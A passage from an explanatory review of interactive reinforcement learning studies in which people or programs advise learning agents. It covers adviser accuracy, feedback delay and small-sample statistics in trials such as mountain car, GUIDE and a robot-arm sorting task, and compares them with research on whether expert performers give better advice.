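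Cruz then added gestures, which the robot read with a depth camera. Speech and gesture each produced an instruction and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the two instructions matched, the software added the confidences. If they differed, it took the more confident instruction and subtracted the smaller confidence from the larger. The combined confidence is ln(1 + φ) / ln 3, where φ is that sum or difference. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, this gives 0.83 when speech and gesture agree and 0.24 when they don't. The learner ignored advice whose confidence fell below a set threshold. Cruz reports that the learner gained more reward, and gained it sooner, with the combined signal.

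This disobedience is better than the random kind in the 2018 study because the learner ignores the advice it is most likely to have misunderstood. However, the learner would still follow mistaken advice that the teacher expresses clearly.

### Students teaching a car

In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022), twenty university students with no experience of machine learning taught the underpowered car in the mountain car task. Ten told the car whether to go left or right next, and it did so. The other ten judged the car's last action, with each "yes" adding 1 to its reward and each "no" subtracting 1. The students had half a second per step to press a key, though they could adjust this. They stopped when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired.

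The exact averages appear in the 2021 study of stored advice, where Bignold and colleagues used them to set up their simulated advisers.

| | Naming the next action | Judging the last action |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that was correct | 94.87% | 48.47% |
| Steps on which students gave advice | 47.32% | 26.86% |

Students who named actions also advised on more than twice as many steps in total. The difference in accuracy is very large for such a small trial (t = 14.58). The evidence for the other results is weaker. Bignold and colleagues counted any p-value up to 0.1146 as significant, citing the small number of participants. That threshold equals the p-value of one of their own comparisons, on how well students felt the car followed their advice, so they appear to have chosen it after seeing the results. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the differences in accuracy and in the number of advised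 steps are significant; the difference in the share of steps has a p-value of 0.11.

The students' judgments of the car's actions were no better than a coin toss, which would have been right about half the time, even though the researchers had explained the solution to everyone beforehand. Bignold and colleagues suggest that the cause was delay. The best policy is to keep accelerating in the direction of travel until the car stops, so the right action is usually the same from one step to the next, and an instruction to go left is likely to be correct even if it arrives a step late. But an untrained car keeps changing its action, so a late "no" meant for one action can be applied to the next one. Shifting every judgment back by a step and scoring it again would test this explanation.

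*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) corrects for the delay in people's feedback. Fifty people with no training in the tasks watched agents learn three simple games and rated them continuously by moving a mouse. The program matched each rating to what the agent had been doing one or two seconds earlier, depending on the game. People gave ratings for ten minutes, and a model that had learned to imitate them supplied ratings for another ten. In the two harder games, the agents' success rates were up to 30% higher than those of agents learning alone. The improvement may not be due to the timing correction, because the ratings were also more finely graded than a yes or no. The trial does show that judgments from untrained people can help a learner.

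In the car trial, 66.22% of judgments were positive. Bignold and colleagues treat anything above 50% as a bias towards praise, but a fairer benchmark would be the share of the car's actions that deserved praise. Too much praise can also change the task. The car lost 1 point for each step and gained 1 for each "yes", so constant praise would remove the incentive to reach the top quickly.

### Errors with a pattern

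When students named actions, their errors clustered in the states where the right action changes from one direction to the other. Bignold and colleagues attribute these errors to late key presses rather than to students not knowing the right action. When Cruz and colleagues varied C in the 2018 study, mistakes were equally likely in every state and independent from step to step.

The pattern affects how much harm mistakes do. On the short route through the table-cleaning task, no two consecutive actions are the same, so an instruction that arrived one step late would always be wrong. If the robot had just made the right move by itself, the late instruction would only be to repeat that move, which under the task's rules wastes a step but never ends the attempt. If the robot had done something else, the late instruction could end the attempt in failure. For example, if it should have dropped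 the sponge at home but moved its hand to the table instead, a late "drop" would ruin the attempt.

Two teachers with the same C can be very different to learn from. A teacher who was always one step late would have a C of 0 on that route, but would do less harm to a robot that already knew the route than a program with a C of 0.75 that chooses the worst action when it errs.

The specialist's and the polymath's errors did follow a pattern, because each teacher gave bad advice in the states it had rarely visited. The students' trial provides little evidence about such errors. The students already knew the solution, so their 94.87% measures how well people carry out a simple rule under time pressure. People who had to work out the task themselves might have gaps in their knowledge like the specialist's.

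When Bignold and colleagues later simulated these students, they kept the average accuracy but made errors equally likely in every state. They found that a learner can safely store such advice if it relies on the advice less over time. This finding therefore applies to errors scattered across states. Late presses would tend to concentrate wrong instructions in the few states where the car has to turn around.

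Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, list seven ways in which human advisers vary: accuracy, availability, delay, shifting goals, a preference for praise or criticism, preconceptions about the task, and the breadth or depth of their knowledge. C and L cover only accuracy and availability. The researchers recommend simulated advisers for early testing because such tests are cheap and repeatable, but say simulated advisers cannot replace people.

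Even people's availability is more complicated than a fixed L, because the students advised more often in states at the edges of the task. The car mostly reached those states once it was already driving well.

People's choice of when to speak can also carry information. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had people rate a robot's movements around them in virtual reality. Some gave feedback whenever they wanted, while others responded to prompts. Unprompted feedback reflected how safe people felt more accurately than prompted feedback did. In the simulations, the teacher speaks at random, so the learner can't infer anything from its silence.

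### Human and artificial advisers for a robot arm

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (Moreira, Rivas and colleagues, 2020) compared human and artificial teachers on the same task. A simulated robot arm had to use camera images to sort six objects by shape and colour onto two tables. It received a reward of 0.4 for each of the first five objects it placed correctly, 1 for the last, and −1 for a misplaced object, which also ended the attempt.

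Before training, every learner filled its memory with 1,000 actions and their results. Learners without a teacher chose every action at random. The others chose 900 at random and took the last 100 from a teacher, which was either a program that had already learned the task or one of 11 people aged 16 to 24. The human teachers had no time limit, so delay could not make their advice worse. All the learners then trained for 300 episodes without help.

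| Teacher | Average total reward (maximum 900) | Gain over learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 369.88 | |
| Program | 606.70 | 64% |
| People | 589.60 | 59% |

The difference between human and artificial teachers was not significant (p = 0.3978), but this does not show that they were equally good. The p-values match a test that treats each of the 300 episodes as a separate observation, so they are little help in judging how much human teachers differ from one another. Moreira and colleagues give totals for three of the learners with human teachers, ranging from 561 to 630. The learner with the lowest total had a teacher who began with wrong advice. That learner earned less at first but still finished far ahead of the average for learners without a teacher.

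Wrong advice probably did little lasting damage for three reasons. The learners stored each instruction with its actual result, so a bad instruction became an example of what not to do. They also used Q-learning, which bases its estimate for a move on the best action available next, not the one the agent actually takes. This means a bad instruction doesn't lower the estimate for the move before it, whereas it does under SARSA in the table-cleaning task. Finally, the advice stopped before training began, so the teacher could not interfere with a learner that already knew what to do.

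### Good players and good coaches

Cruz and colleagues ended their 2018 paper by suggesting that their result might also apply to people, since a good soccer player is not necessarily a good soccer trainer. They knew of no studies that confirmed this. In *Tips From the Top* (2022), Levari, Gilbert and Wilson tested a similar idea in experiments with 8,693 people.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice* describes a study in which 100 people played six rounds of Word Scramble, where players have 60 seconds to find words in a grid of letters, and then wrote advice for future players. Another 2,085 people played one round, and some read advice from a randomly chosen adviser before playing five more. The advice helped, but advice from the best players helped no more, on average, than advice from the others. A similar study with darts had much the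 same result.

People who read the top players' advice thought it had helped them more, although they knew nothing about who had written it. The best players had made more suggestions, and the number of suggestions was the only one of seven properties that consistently predicted how helpful the advice seemed. That number did not correlate with how much the advice actually helped.

These results support the idea that doing a task well and teaching it well can be separate skills, but less strongly than the table-cleaning study, where the agent with the most reward was a worse teacher than the polymath. In Word Scramble, the best players were about as good at advising as the other players.

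The experiments also did not test breadth of experience, which was the polymath's advantage. Levari and his colleagues suggest that top performers may overlook basics they find obvious, explain themselves poorly, or offer more advice than a learner can use. A program that looks up one action in a table and passes it on has none of these problems. The soccer comparison may be right about people, but for reasons that don't apply to the robots.

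Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, points out that the experiments covered only advice on how to do something, and that a top performer's advice on what to do may still be worth following. A successful investor may be unable to teach investing but still know which shares to buy. Policy shaping is advice on what to do, so the experiments give little reason to ignore a teacher's own performance there. Young also notes that the players had only a short time to apply what they read, and that longer advice might have helped later.

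Other researchers have looked for traits that predict who will teach an agent well. In the GUIDE trial, Zhang and colleagues gave participants six short tests of reactions, prediction and spatial reasoning. On average, the 15 highest scorers trained better agents than the whole group of 50, and the tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes best predicted how well a person's agent would perform. Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024), in *CREW*, found the same tendency with a different learning method, though the link was clearly significant in only one of three games. The GUIDE participants were new to the tasks, so their results can't show whether broad experience makes a person a better teacher.

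### Trials from 2025 and 2026

More recent trials have studied other ways of teaching. In *InterPReT* (2026), 34 people without specialist training taught a simulated car to drive around a track. The car learned by imitating their demonstrations, not from reward. Participants could test the car as often as they liked, with a minimum of four tests before they stopped teaching. Some could not reliably finish the track themselves, so they demonstrated it in separate segments. A teacher who performs poorly overall can therefore still demonstrate every part of the task, which is closer to the polymath's strength than to the specialist's.

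*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a trial in which ten people with experience of reinforcement learning taught simulated robots by saying which behaviours they preferred. Each spent 21 minutes comparing behaviours in pairs and 21 minutes using a tool that showed whole groups of them. The group tool produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. If the two methods were equally good, the group tool would still do better in at least seven sessions about 17% of the time.

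In *Teaching is a Process* (2026), people watched a robot learn and imagined themselves as its teacher, but could not intervene. The study can show how people think about teaching, but not whether their advice would have helped.

Small samples are common in this field. In their review, Coroiu and colleagues found 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which robots learned from real people and the researchers measured effects on both. Ten studies had fewer than 25 participants. The review cites eight studies that measured how much feedback people gave, but only two that measured whether it was correct.
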